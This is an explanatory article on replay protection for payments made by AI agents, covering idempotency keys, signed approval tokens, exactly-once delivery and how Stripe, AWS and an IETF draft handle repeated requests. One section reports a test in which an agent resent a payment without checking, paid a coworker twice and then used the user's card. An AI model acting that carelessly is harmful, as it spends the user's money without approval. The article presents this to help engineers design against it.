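# Idempotency keys, nonces and replay of approved agent requests

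## What goes wrong when an approved request is sent twice or to the wrong place?

An AI agent is a language model that acts on outside systems, such as a payment service or an email account, by calling tools in a loop. Some of its actions cost money or are hard to undo, so many operators require a person, or a policy written in advance, to approve each such action before the agent carries it out. The approved request then passes through several programs and at least one network, any of which can deliver it twice, late or to the wrong recipient. As a result, one approval can lead to two payments, or to a payment that nobody approved.

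The methods services use to guard against this are called replay protection. Banks and websites have relied on most of them for decades. They matter more with AI agents because often nobody is watching each request, and the model itself may determine what the agent does after an error.

### The parties to one payment

Suppose the accounts manager of a small company asks an agent to deal with the month's invoices. The agent reads invoice 1042 and proposes to pay the supplier the $480 due. The manager looks at the proposal and clicks "approve". The click goes to an issuer, a program the company trusts to turn approvals into approval tokens. An approval token is a piece of data that proves to a service that someone gave an approval. The payment service holds the company's account and moves the money when it receives a request with a token it accepts.

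The model has no network connection of its own. It usually acts by emitting a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments, here a payee, an amount and an invoice number. A client program runs the call and appends the result to the conversation, and the next request to the model carries the whole history. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a study of how agents react to failed calls, describes this arrangement. The client program is part of the harness, the software around the model that runs its tool calls, keeps its state and may retry on its own. Reading the invoice has no side effect, meaning a lasting change in the world, but the payment call has one once the payment service debits the account.

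The harness starts a timer when it sends the request. If no reply arrives within, say, 30 seconds, it stops waiting and reports a timeout. *Same Error, Different Recovery* notes that a timeout alone does not establish that the operation failed.

Issuers usually sign their tokens. A common format is the JSON Web Token (JWT), a string in three parts: a header that names the signing method, a payload that holds the statements, and a signature that the issuer computes from the other two parts with a key. The payload for the manager's approval might state the issuer, the payee, the amount and an expiry time ten minutes away. Anyone who holds an ordinary signed JWT can read it, but nobody without the key can change it unnoticed, for example by turning 480 into 4,800. *APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for access to online services, relies on signatures in this way. A change to any field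 of its tokens, including the amount or the payment reference, makes the signature check fail. However, the signature does not limit how often or where somebody presents the unaltered token.

### A retry pays twice

The payment service receives the request, debits $480 and sends a confirmation, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. Thirty seconds later the harness reports a timeout, and the agent sends the request again. This is a retry, which is a repeat of a request sent because the first attempt returned an error or its outcome is unknown. The service receives a well-formed request to pay the supplier $480 and pays it, bringing the total paid to $960.

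The model may not have chosen to resend the request. Harnesses and network libraries can retry automatically after a timeout, in which case the model makes one call and receives one success response. The manager's approval doesn't prevent this if only the harness checks for it. The harness checks before it sends the first request, and the retry starts after that point, so nobody asks the manager again.

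*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports a test in which an agent made the same payment twice. The agent had to send $200 through the payment app Venmo to each of the user's eight coworkers and then email them. The experimenters planted one fault, which made the first payment, to a coworker named Alex, return an HTTP 500 (the general code for a server error) even though it had gone through. In one attempt, the agent looked up its payments to Alex, found the $200 and went on to the other seven. In another, it restarted the payments from Alex before checking anything. Alex received a second $200, the Venmo balance ran out, and the agent paid the last coworker with the user's card.

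The task's own evaluator missed the duplicate payment. It checked only who had received money and whether each payment was for $200, and both were correct. A bookkeeper who checked only the supplier and amount on invoice 1042 would also miss the duplicate.

Whether a repeated request does harm depends on the operation. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* points out that a blind retry is harmless when the request only sets a value, such as an alarm's snooze time. If the agent sets the snooze to ten minutes twice, it is still ten minutes. Engineers call such an operation idempotent, meaning that it has the same effect whether the system carries it out once or many times. A payment is not idempotent, because each repeat transfers more money.

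Current agents do not resend a request every time a reply goes missing. In experiments for *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), six frontier models repeated a write (a request that changes something) in only 0.5% of the cases where it had taken effect but the acknowledgement was lost. The figure was 8% when the service returned a misleading HTTP 500 instead. At those rates, 1,000 payments that went through without a proper confirmation would produce about five duplicates if the acknowledgements were lost and about 80 if the service returned HTTP 500 errors. The models did far worse when the first request was slow and took effect later, so the low figures are a poor guide to network trouble in general.

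### A used approval works a second time

Now suppose the first payment went through and the confirmation arrived. The approval token still exists. If the harness returned it to the model as a tool result, it is in the conversation history, which the harness sends to the model at every turn. A few minutes later, the agent reads a list that still shows invoice 1042 as open, so it makes a new payment request and attaches the old token. This is a replay, which means presenting a request or an approval token again after it has been used.

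When an approved payment token is sent a second time, the payment service finds that the signature is valid and that the token has two minutes left before it expires, so it pays again. Both checks worked correctly. A signature check is a calculation on the token and a key, so it gives the same result each time if the token has not changed. *APEX* therefore treats signature checks as not enough by themselves and has the service record which tokens have been spent.

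Payment protocols built for agents can fail in the same way. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) examines Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which an approval is a signed "mandate". One threat it lists is that a valid mandate is submitted repeatedly before it expires, often during aggressive retry loops or race conditions, where two processes act at the same time without accounting for each other. A shorter validity period leaves less time for a replay, but a retry loop may resubmit the mandate within seconds.

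When a payment is sent twice, the seller can lose instead of the payer. x402 is a protocol in which a client attaches a payment to an ordinary web request and the server grants access to something in return. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) shows how a client can reuse one payment to get the service several times, unless the server claims the payment for one particular resource before granting access.

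### An approval works for the wrong invoice or service

The same supplier has also sent invoice 1057, again for $480, and the manager is withholding payment and disputing it because the goods never came. The token names the payee and the amount but no invoice. If the agent attaches the token to a payment for invoice 1057, the signature is valid, the payee and amount match, and the payment service pays the disputed invoice. To prevent this, the token would have to include the invoice number, and the service would have to compare that number with the one in the request.

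A token can also reach the wrong service. If the company uses two payment services that trust the same issuer, the second may accept a token issued for the first. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* calls this cross-context replay, in which someone redirects a mandate meant for one task or merchant to another. The signature remains valid even though the payment differs from what the user intended.

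A record of spent tokens does not prevent this, because the payment for invoice 1057 may be the token's first use. The record can even make matters worse, because when the agent later tries to pay invoice 1042, the service will refuse the token as spent and the bill the manager approved will go unpaid. If two payment services keep separate records, each would accept the token once.

### Accidents and attacks

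The three failures so far have been accidents, but an attacker can also cause each of them deliberately. The attacker needs only a copy of the token and does not have to break the signature or guess a password. Copies turn up in places that people guard less carefully than a bank login. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* describes an adversary with access to a company's monitoring systems who collects valid mandates from debug logs and traces, the records that engineers keep to follow a request through their systems.

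A thief who resends a logged request may send the payment service exactly the same bytes as a harness retrying that request. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* classifies replay as an attack but says that ordinary engineering is often the cause. Client software and load balancers, which spread traffic over several servers, retry requests, and parallel workers can submit the same payment at once.

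A service can look for clues in the sender's network address or in the timing, but these can mislead. A harmless retry may arrive by a different route from the original, and a thief inside the company's monitoring system may share the company's network. The motive hardly affects whether to move the money, since the second $480 is wrong either way, but it does affect what has to happen afterwards. After an accident, the sender needs to learn that the payment went through so that the retries stop. If the request was stolen, somebody has to find the leak and revoke what the thief holds.

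Two identical requests may also both be genuine. A company that orders the same part twice in a month can owe the same supplier $480 twice. A service that refused every request resembling an earlier one would leave real bills unpaid, so it needs another way to tell a duplicate from a new request.

### What a duplicate costs to undo

The best-known recent case from ordinary banking involved no AI and no reported attacker. On Christmas Day 2021, Santander's British bank made some 75,000 payments a second time. *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day* (Harty, 2021) reports that the duplicates came to £130 million. The original payments came from about 2,000 business customers, and LBC, a British radio station, repeated a report in The Times that the recipients included employees and suppliers of those businesses. Harty attributes the error to a scheduling issue that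 the bank had since fixed, which is too vague to tell whether a lost reply played any part. The case shows that software can duplicate a large batch of legitimate payments without anyone tampering with them.

The second payments came out of Santander's own reserves, so its customers lost nothing. To get the money back, Santander had to approach the recipients directly and work with their banks, including Barclays, HSBC and NatWest. Six days later, a spokesperson told Harty that the recovery was working effectively but declined to say how much had come back.

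A small company whose agent pays twice has no such reserves. It can ask the supplier for a refund or, if it paid by card, dispute the charge. TechRound reports that the Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group, has warned that agents could overwhelm existing dispute systems if they keep making mistakes such as ordering duplicate products. Those systems assume that a person decided on each payment. In the same article, Monica Eaton, the head of the dispute firm Chargebacks911, argues that the question of who authorised a purchase no longer has "a clean answer" once an agent makes it. The answer seems clearer for a plain duplicate, since the manager authorised only one payment of $480, but this is hard to prove when both requests carry the same valid token. AP2 keeps records for such disputes, and Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains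 that they can show what information each participant received. However, the money has already moved by the time of a dispute.

Checking tokens cannot catch every double payment. Stripe's *Duplicate payments*, a guide for finance teams, lists failed confirmations and network interruptions among the causes, but also suppliers recorded under two names, invoice numbers in slightly different formats, and two departments approving the same invoice in parallel. In that last case, each payment has its own approval, so the payment service has no grounds for refusing either, and the company has to fix the problem in its bookkeeping.

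### Three questions for the payment service

For everything else, the payment service has to settle three questions before it moves the $480.

A service can tell whether a request repeats an earlier one if the client attaches an idempotency key, a value that the client chooses once and sends again with every retry. The key does not help when an agent comes back minutes later with a new request and an old token, because a new request would normally carry a new key.

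To detect a reused approval, the service needs a single-use identifier in the token, such as a nonce (a value that a service should accept only once) or the jti field of a JWT, and a record of the identifiers it has already accepted. The service can't use this record to detect problems with a token's first use.

The token has to name its audience, meaning the service the issuer intends it for, and the invoice. The service has to compare both with the request it receives, to check that the manager approved a payment through this service and for this invoice.

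## Why can a sender not know whether a timed-out request took effect?

A payment service has to recognise repeated requests itself, because the program that resends a request often has no way to determine whether the first one took effect. A timeout on the $480 payment for invoice 1042 shows only that the harness received no reply within 30 seconds. Neither more careful programming nor a better network removes this uncertainty.

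### Three histories behind one timeout

Suppose the harness sends the payment request at 09:00:00 and stops waiting at 09:00:30. The network may have dropped the request, in which case no money will move. The payment service may have debited the account, but the network dropped the reply. Or the request may still be queued at a busy server, and the debit will happen at 09:02. A request that takes effect after the sender has timed out is a late commit.

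The harness gets the same result each time. The obvious remedy is a read-back, a query that checks whether an earlier write took effect. The table shows how many payments the supplier receives with and without a resend just after a check at 09:01.

| What happened | Payments found at 09:01 | Total at 09:05 without a retry | Total at 09:05 with a retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network lost the request | 0 | 0 | 1 |
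| Network lost the reply | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Request still in flight | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If the reply was lost, the check finds the payment. It finds no payment in the other two cases, although the harness should resend the request in only one of them. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* calls such cases observation-equivalent because the sender gets the same response in both, and every query it makes before the write becomes visible returns the same result.

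Delays in a service's records also make it harder to know whether a request took effect. In the paper's simulated mail service, an email appears in sent-mail searches only after two minutes, so a sender that checks after one minute will miss an email that has already gone out.

Some errors are clearer than a timeout. If the harness could not open a connection, it never sent the request. If the reply reports insufficient funds, the payment failed. However, the HTTP 500 in the Venmo test came back for a payment that had gone through.

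### A receipt from the network is not enough

The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed each message delivery by returning a small packet to the sender. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) reports that this was never very helpful to applications, because the receiving computer could still crash after delivery but before completing the requested action. Only the receiving application can tell the sender whether it carried out the action.

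A delivery receipt for the invoice 1042 request would show that the request arrived, but not whether the payment service had debited the account. The service's reply would show that, but it travels over the same network and can get lost too.

Saltzer and his co-authors drew a general rule, the end-to-end argument, from cases like this. If a function depends on what the applications at the two ends know, the network between them cannot provide it completely. The network may offer a partial version to improve performance, but the applications still have to do their own checking. In their example from MIT, a network verified data on each hop between gateways but not while a gateway stored it. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Programmers had assumed the network was reliable, and some of an operating system's source files were corrupted before anyone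 noticed. The owners had to compare the files by hand with old printed listings.

### The Two Generals

Asking the harness to confirm that a reply arrived doesn't help the payment service deal with lost replies. A puzzle that the computer scientist Jim Gray described in 1978, now known as the Two Generals' Problem, shows why. In the version in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), two divisions of an army are camped on hills above an enemy in the valley. They win if both attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone loses. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who normally needs an hour for the trip but may get lost or be captured.

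General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so A will not attack yet. General B therefore sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. A now knows that B has the plan, but B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A will not attack without it. A would have to acknowledge the acknowledgement, but would then have the same doubt about that message, so the generals cannot attack even though every message arrives.

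To prove this, suppose some plan works, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which the generals can attack. The number cannot be zero, because then B would not have heard of the attack. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if that message never arrives. The generals could therefore attack with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest. *Common knowledge revisited* restates the result as a theorem that under any correct protocol for this problem, neither general ever attacks.

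Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A guaranteed simultaneous attack requires all of these levels of knowledge, and each delivered message adds at most one.

The result shows that two parties cannot be guaranteed to act together, each certain that the other is acting, if the network may lose any message. Paying a supplier does not require that guarantee. The payment service can debit the account as soon as the request arrives, and the payment is valid even if confirmation reaches the harness late or never. A reply confirms that the payment happened, so the outcome is uncertain only when no reply arrives.

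Halpern and Moses find that real systems can often achieve eventual coordination, which is a weaker requirement than coordination at one agreed moment. In lecture notes for a systems course, Dahlin calls the generals' problem "just impossible" and turns to a related problem he can solve, getting a message delivered at least once.

### At most once, at least once, exactly once

Engineers distinguish three guarantees. Under at-most-once, the side effect happens once or not at all. Under at-least-once, it happens one or more times. Under exactly-once, it happens one time.

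If the network makes no copies of its own, a sender gets at-most-once by never retrying, and it gets at-least-once by retrying until a reply arrives. Both have a cost. Take a company whose agents make 100,000 writes a day, of which 0.2% time out, and assume that half of the timed-out writes took effect. That makes 200 timeouts and 100 hidden successes. If the harness retries all 200 blindly, it creates 100 duplicates a day. If it retries none of them, 100 required actions never happen. With payments of $480 each, the choice is between overpaying suppliers by $48,000 a day and leaving $48,000 of bills unpaid. (The retries can time out too, but at the same rate that would happen less than once every two days.)

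*Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984) describes an early system that did better than either policy. A remote procedure call lets a program run a procedure on another computer almost as if it were local, which is roughly what a harness does when it calls a payment tool. The system guaranteed that if a call returned, the procedure had run exactly once. If the caller got an error instead, the procedure had run either once or not at all, and the error did not indicate which.

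Each call in this system carried an identifier containing the calling machine, the calling process and a sequence number that only went up. The sending machine resent a packet until it got an acknowledgement. The receiving machine kept a table of the last number it had seen from each process and discarded any call whose number was not higher, so a repeated packet never ran the procedure twice.

Birrell and Nelson also decided against a time limit on calls. The caller sent occasional probes and kept waiting, indefinitely if necessary, as long as the other machine acknowledged them. It was unsure of the call's outcome only after a crash or a breakdown in communication. A harness with a 30-second timer loses this advantage, because it can stop waiting for a payment that is merely slow before it learns the outcome.

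The sequence numbers protected only against copies the system itself had made. If the calling program received an error and made the call again, the new call got a new number and the other machine ran it. Saltzer and his co-authors identified the same limit in networks generally. A network can remove the duplicates it creates, but when an application retries, its second request looks like a different message. They concluded that the application has to detect its own duplicates, and that the same check can also catch the network's. TCP, which carries most web traffic, has this limit too. It discards repeated packets but treats a second payment request as new data, so it does nothing to stop a harness from paying an invoice twice.

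### Is exactly-once impossible?

No protocol can guarantee that a request will cross an unreliable network in a single attempt, or that the sender will know the outcome by a deadline. In that sense, programmers are right when they say, as they often do, that exactly-once delivery is impossible. But a payment service only has to make sure that the money moves once, which is possible under conditions that many services can meet.

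Lampson (1993), in *Reliable Messages and Connection Establishment*, describes a protocol for delivering every message to the application exactly once. The sender attaches an unused identifier to its message and sends the message repeatedly until it gets an acknowledgement. The receiver keeps a set of identifiers that it has not yet accepted. When a message arrives with one of these, the receiver accepts the message, removes the identifier from the set and sends an acknowledgement after delivering the message to the application. If another copy arrives, the receiver acknowledges it again without delivering it. The guarantee holds provided that both sides keep these records in storage that survives a crash. Lampson notes that the protocol is widely used under names resembling "queuing system".

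In practice, exactly-once means the sender repeats the request as often as necessary and the receiver detects the repeats. The request for invoice 1042 might reach the payment service five times, but the service debits the account only the first time.

The receiver has to save a durable record of every message, because otherwise it can't tell after a crash whether it has already acted on one. Lampson thought this was too much overhead for many uses, and that losing a message was usually less harmful than delivering it twice. The requirement is easier for a payment service to meet, because it has to store every debit durably anyway. But it must save the identifier and the debit in one step. If it crashes after saving only the debit, a retry pays the supplier again. If it crashes after saving only the identifier, it will reject every retry and the supplier won't be paid.

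Some designs need less memory than this. Liskov, Shrira and Wroclawski's *Efficient At-Most-Once Messages Based on Synchronized Clocks* describes a protocol that detects every duplicate even when the receiver has stored nothing about the sender.

The saying still holds for a sender that gives up. Lampson treats an expired timeout like a crash, so the protocol reports failure even though the message may have arrived or may still arrive. From then on, the protocol guarantees only at-most-once delivery. The network also has to recover eventually, since no protocol can deliver a supplier's payment over a connection that stays broken.

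### Checking first or reusing one key

Many services don't recognise repeated requests, which leaves the sender to prevent duplicates. The natural policy is to check whether the payment exists and resend it only if it doesn't. Jiapeng Li's *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* proves two propositions about when a sender can rely on this policy and what works when it can't.

Proposition 1 concerns a non-idempotent write to a service that accepts no idempotency key. Any policy that acts only on what the sender can observe, and that always completes the task within some time limit if the first request is lost, will produce a duplicate if the first request instead commits late enough.

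The proof compares two worlds. Suppose that the request for invoice 1042 times out at 09:00, that the sender's policy always finishes within ten minutes, and that the service's list of payments lags by two minutes. In the first world, the network has lost the request. The supplier can then get paid only if the sender retries, so the sender must do so at some point, say 09:06. In the second world, the request is stuck in a queue and will execute at 09:15. Every query up to 09:06 gives the same result in both worlds, so the sender also retries in the second. When the original request executes at 09:15, the supplier has been paid twice, for a total of $960. A randomized policy fails in the same way, because its random choices can't depend on a difference that the sender can't observe.

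Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem. A sender that waits an hour can handle the 15-minute delay but not one of 90 minutes. Checking is still useful, because it detects any payment whose reply was lost, once that payment is visible. If five of the 100 hidden successes in the earlier calculation were still in flight when the sender checked and retried, checking would cut the duplicates from 100 a day to five.

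Each way around this result drops one of its assumptions. If the service guarantees that no request will execute more than five minutes after a timeout, the sender can wait those five minutes plus the two-minute lag, check at 09:07 and trust the answer. Few services document such a limit, according to the paper, and guessing one is risky. When delays in its simulations ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a policy that assumed a one-hour limit still produced duplicates in 16% of episodes. The sender can also ask a person to resolve the problem instead of retrying, but then it no longer guarantees that the task gets done. The proposition does not apply if the service lets the sender cancel the first request, because the proof assumes that the delayed request executes whatever the sender does.

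Proposition 2 shows that an idempotency key solves the problem. The sender attaches a key to the first attempt and repeats the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement. The service must execute each key at most once and answer repeats with the original outcome. If a batch of writes is interrupted partway, the service must also resume where it stopped. Under these conditions, the request takes effect exactly once, whether the first attempt was lost, executed, late, half finished or delivered twice.

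Every copy of the request carries the same key, including any still in a queue, so at most one can take effect. The sender keeps resending the request until it gets an acknowledgement, so at least one does.

Proposition 2 applies only if the retry carries the same key as the first attempt. If the first attempt had no key, or the retry has a new one, the service can't match them. The service must also keep the key for as long as any copy of the request might arrive; the next section covers how long services keep keys in practice. The proof also assumes that an acknowledgement eventually gets through. A sender that stops retrying before then won't cause a duplicate, but it won't know whether it has paid.

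The sender does not need to know what happened to its request. It can do the same thing in every case because the payment service, which receives every copy that gets through, decides whether to pay.

### When several layers retry

The earlier calculation assumed one retry for each timeout, but several programs in the chain may retry independently. If the model calls the payment tool up to three times, the harness attempts each tool call up to three times, and the network library sends each request up to three times, one intended payment can become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests.

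Three attempts is a realistic figure. AWS's *Retries and Timeouts*, a guide to an Amazon cloud client library, gives it as the default maximum. The guide also lists the errors that trigger an automatic retry. They include failed attempts to connect, after which a retry is safe, but also read timeouts and connections closed by the server, after which the request may already have taken effect.

These totals depend on counting attempts, which are easy to confuse with retries. Three retries after a first attempt make four attempts, so three such layers produce 64 requests, instead of the 27 produced by three attempts per layer. The tutorial site awesome-everything attributes the figure of 64 to an example in Google's handbook on running large services. In an engineering guide that summarises Amazon's advice, Nextpoint calculates that five layers with three tries each would multiply the load on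 the last service by 243, and recommends retrying at only one point in the chain.

All 27 requests are sent only if every attempt appears to fail. This would almost never happen if timeouts were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.2%, but faults tend to last. If the payment service can receive requests while its replies are blocked for several minutes, each layer may use up all its attempts, and all 27 requests may take effect.

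A key limits the damage, but how far depends on which program creates it and when.

| Where the key comes from | Different keys in 27 requests | Total paid if all arrive |
|---|---|---|
| No key | None | $12,960 |
| Library creates one for each call it receives | 9 | $4,320 |
| Harness creates one for each tool call | 3 | $1,440 |
| Harness creates one for the approved payment | 1 | $480 |

A key generated by the library covers only the library's own three attempts, for the same reason that Birrell and Nelson's sequence numbers did not cover a program that called again. To keep the total at $480, the harness has to create the key before the first attempt and reuse it whenever the model requests the same approved payment again.

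## How do idempotency keys make a retry safe, and where do they stop working?

Creating the key before the first attempt helps only if the payment service uses it. Services handle keys differently, so a retry may return the original result, repeat an old error or pay the supplier again.

### What the service does with a key

*Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, Brandur Leach's post on the blog of the payment company Stripe, sets out the basic scheme. How the service handles a retry depends on how far the first attempt got. If the service has no record of the idempotency key, it processes the request normally. If the first attempt finished but the reply was lost, it returns the stored result. If the first attempt stopped partway, the service continues the work, or starts again if its database undid that attempt.

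Leach's *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres* gives a full version with code. The service keeps a database table with one row for each key. For invoice 1042, it would work roughly like this:

1. The service looks up the row for this account and this key. If there is none, it creates a locked row containing the request's parameters. The database allows only one row per account and key, so two copies that arrive together can't both create one.
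2. If the row exists, the service compares the stored parameters with the new ones. If the payee or the amount differs, it returns an error and pays nothing.
3. If another process has locked the row, the service returns an HTTP 409, the code for a conflict. If the row is unlocked and unfinished, the service locks it.
4. The service pays the supplier.
5. It stores the response in the row, marks the row as finished and unlocks it.
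6. It answers later requests with the same key from the stored response.

The lock needs a time limit, because a server that crashed while holding it would otherwise block every retry. But if the first process is only slow, a retry that arrives after the limit starts a second process alongside it. Leach's design has other safeguards against a double charge, but a service that relied on the lock alone could pay twice.

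### A crash between the payment and the record

Steps 4 and 5 are separate, so a crash between them can still lead to a second payment. A database transaction prevents this when the payment is a change in the service's own database, such as moving $480 from one customer's balance to another's. A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the service puts the transfer and the finished row in the same transaction, a crash can't leave one saved without the other.

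Paying a supplier who banks elsewhere is harder, because the service has to call another system. Undoing its own transaction doesn't bring back money that another bank has already sent. Leach applies the same caution to calls within one company, such as those to Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs. Kafka fails so rarely that programmers are tempted to treat it as part of the transaction. Two-phase commit can make several systems commit or cancel together, but Leach considers it too complex and time-consuming to be common.

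He instead divides the work into stages, with a checkpoint after each. The payment service would first save the key, then record a pending payment of $480 and save a checkpoint in the same transaction. Next it would send the transfer to the bank with a second idempotency key, built from the row number. Once the bank replied, the service would save its reference and a new checkpoint. If the service crashed while waiting, a retry would resume from the last checkpoint and call the bank with the same second key, so the bank would pay only once.

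This works only if the bank also accepts keys. If it doesn't, the payment service can't determine after a timeout whether the payment went through, which is the same problem the harness had. Leach recommends marking such an operation as permanently failed unless the bank's error indicates that a retry is safe. That avoids a duplicate, but the company may see a failure for a payment that went through.

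Some outside effects, such as emailing a receipt, can wait. The service can save a "send receipt" job in the same transaction as the payment, and a background program can send the email later. If the database undoes the payment, it also undoes the job, so no receipt goes out. The program may still send a receipt twice if it crashes after sending the email but before recording that it did.

Leach also suggests a "completer", a program that finds requests whose clients have given up and finishes them. This helps a shopper whose phone lost its connection, but if an agent has given up and is about to pay another way, the completer commits the original request late.

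### Stripe's two sets of rules

Stripe runs two versions of its API (the set of requests its servers accept), and most operations are still in v1. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, a v1 client sends a key of up to 255 characters in the Idempotency-Key header. Once the operation has begun, Stripe saves the status code and body of its response and returns them to every retry with that key. The returned copy carries the header "Idempotent-Replayed: true", according to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, so a harness can tell that its retry did not start a new payment.

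Stripe rejects a request that reuses an idempotency key with different parameters. It added this check in September 2015 (Stripe, *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters*, 2015). Before then, it returned an error only if a client reused the key for a different kind of request.

Stripe saves nothing if a v1 request fails before the operation begins, for example because a parameter is invalid or the client has sent too many requests, so the client can fix the problem and try again. Stripe also saves nothing when it returns a 409 because another request with the same key is still running. The client should then wait and resend with the same key, because a new key could start a second payment. Stripe's *Error codes* attributes this error to client software sending duplicate requests simultaneously.

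Stripe's v1 API also saves HTTP 500 errors, and this rule causes the most trouble. Stripe tells clients to treat a 500 as an unknown outcome, since the operation may have had side effects. But a retry with the same key returns the same 500, even if Stripe has since repaired the payment, so an agent can't learn the outcome by retrying. If it switches to a new key, it may pay twice. Stripe advises clients to look up the payment, inspect the request in its dashboard and watch for webhooks, the messages it sends to a customer's server when something changes. After an incident, Stripe tries to reconcile failed operations, but it doesn't promise to resolve all of them.

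In *Stripe V2* (2024), Leach, who had left the company by then, bluntly criticised this behaviour. He wrote that users never got a clear answer about what had happened, and their best hope was that an engineer would eventually repair the charge by hand. Even the sample code in his own Postgres article makes this mistake. It marks a key as finished, with a 503 error, after almost any failed call to Stripe, including a lost connection. Later retries would return that 503, although the article's text expects them to succeed once Stripe is back.

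API v2 handles failures differently, as Stripe's *API v2 overview* sets out.

| | API v1 | API v2 |
|---|---|---|
| First request succeeded | Returns the saved response | Changes nothing further and returns an updated response |
| First request failed partway | Returns the saved error | Runs the failed work again and returns the new response |
| How long Stripe recognises a repeat | At least 24 hours | 30 days |
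| Requests that can carry a key | POST (create or update) | POST and DELETE |

If a v2 retry can no longer succeed, Stripe returns an error with the reason. Stripe also generates a key when the client supplies none. The generated key is unlikely to help after a timeout, because a second request without a key would presumably get a different one.

### A standard still in draft

A harness that calls many services has to follow each one's rules for idempotency keys. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has been discussing a common header for years. Jena and Dalal (2020) first proposed one that November in *The Idempotency HTTP Header Field*. A working group took up the proposal and issued its own first version in July 2021 (IETF, *I-D Action*, 2021). Version 08, published on 22 October 2026, is still a draft. It expires on 25 April 2027, and until then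 readers may cite it only as work in progress.

In that version, Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, recommend three error codes:

- 400 if the operation requires a key and the request has none.
- 422 if the client reuses a key with different content.
- 409 if the first request is still running.

After a 400 or a 422, the client has to correct the request before it retries, while after a 409 it only has to wait. Separate codes help a harness choose between the two. But Leach's sample code returns 409 both for changed parameters and for a request in progress, so a harness can't tell from the code alone whether waiting will help.

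Ripple, a payments company, already uses 409 and 422 in this way. Its documentation page *Idempotency* says that a 409 comes with a suggestion to retry after one second. Ripple replays only successful responses and deletes the key's record after a failure so the client can try again. This is safe as long as a request it counts as failed has not moved any money.

The draft lets a service compare requests by a "fingerprint" computed from their content, which may cover the whole request or only selected fields. If the fingerprint covers the whole request, the service would reject a genuine retry in which the harness had updated a timestamp. If it covers only the payee and the amount, the service would not distinguish invoice 1042 from the disputed invoice 1057, which is also for $480. An agent that reused the key for 1042 to pay 1057 would then get back the old success response and wrongly record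 1057 as paid.

The fingerprint and the composite lookup key are both optional. The composite key combines the client's key with something only the service knows about that client, and Jena and colleagues recommend it as a security measure. If a service looks up the client's key alone, an attacker who guesses another customer's key may be able to fetch that customer's stored response. A key such as "invoice-1042" would be easy to guess.

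The draft sets no minimum time for keeping keys and only asks services to publish their policy. For a retry after the first request has finished, it recommends a response "consistent with the request being completed according to the user's intent". That wording is new in version 08, and the working group is still discussing it. It seems closer to Stripe's v2 behavior than to returning a saved 500 error, but services could interpret it differently.

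According to the draft, a client can't assume that an unfamiliar server will respect the header, so a harness that adds a key to every request gets no protection from services that ignore it. Services that support keys also differ in how they accept them. The draft lists PayPal, which uses a header called PayPal-Request-Id, and Square, which expects the key in the request body.

### Amazon's answer to a repeat

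In January 2021, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced Malcolm Featonby's *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs*, which describes an approach meant to let a client retry every error except a validation error until the request succeeds. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* accordingly recommends retrying after any 500-series error from EC2, which rents out virtual computers. A harness that retries all 500s can therefore make progress with EC2, while Stripe's v1 API would keep returning the same error.

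Featonby's service answers a retry with what Featonby calls a semantically equivalent response, rather than an exact copy of the first. For example, a client might ask EC2 for a new instance and get the status "pending". If it repeats the request with the same key a few minutes later, EC2 describes the same instance, now with the status "running", and does not start a second one.

He considers a simpler alternative, returning an "already exists" error. This would prevent a duplicate, but the client could not tell whether its own request or someone else's had created the resource. An agent that got the reply "invoice 1042 is already paid" would have the same problem, because a colleague might have paid the invoice by hand while the agent's payment was still queued.

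If a retry of a launch request arrives after somebody has shut the instance down, EC2 returns the original instance with the status "terminated" and does not launch a replacement. To do this, it keeps the key for the lifetime of the instance plus an interval long enough for any late request to arrive or become invalid.

AWS's guidance on this point varies. *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* recommends repeating the first response, even if the underlying state has changed since. For a supplier payment, a response that gives the current state looks more useful. If the first response was "processing" and the supplier's bank later sent the money back, a retry would still return "processing".

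### Random keys, order keys and content hashes

Stripe and the IETF draft both suggest that clients use a random identifier as the key, such as a version 4 UUID, which has 122 random bits and so about 5.3 × 10^36 possible values. A billion such keys form about 5 × 10^17 pairs. Dividing the number of pairs by the number of possible values gives a chance of about 1 in 10^19 that at least two keys match. With only 64 random bits, the chance for the same number of keys would be about 2.7%.

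Accidental matches between random UUIDs aren't a practical problem, but a harness that loses its key can't generate the same one again. It therefore has to save the key before the first attempt, in storage that survives a crash. Stripe gives this advice for any application that retries after a restart. Its client libraries can generate keys automatically, but those keys cover only the retries the libraries make themselves.

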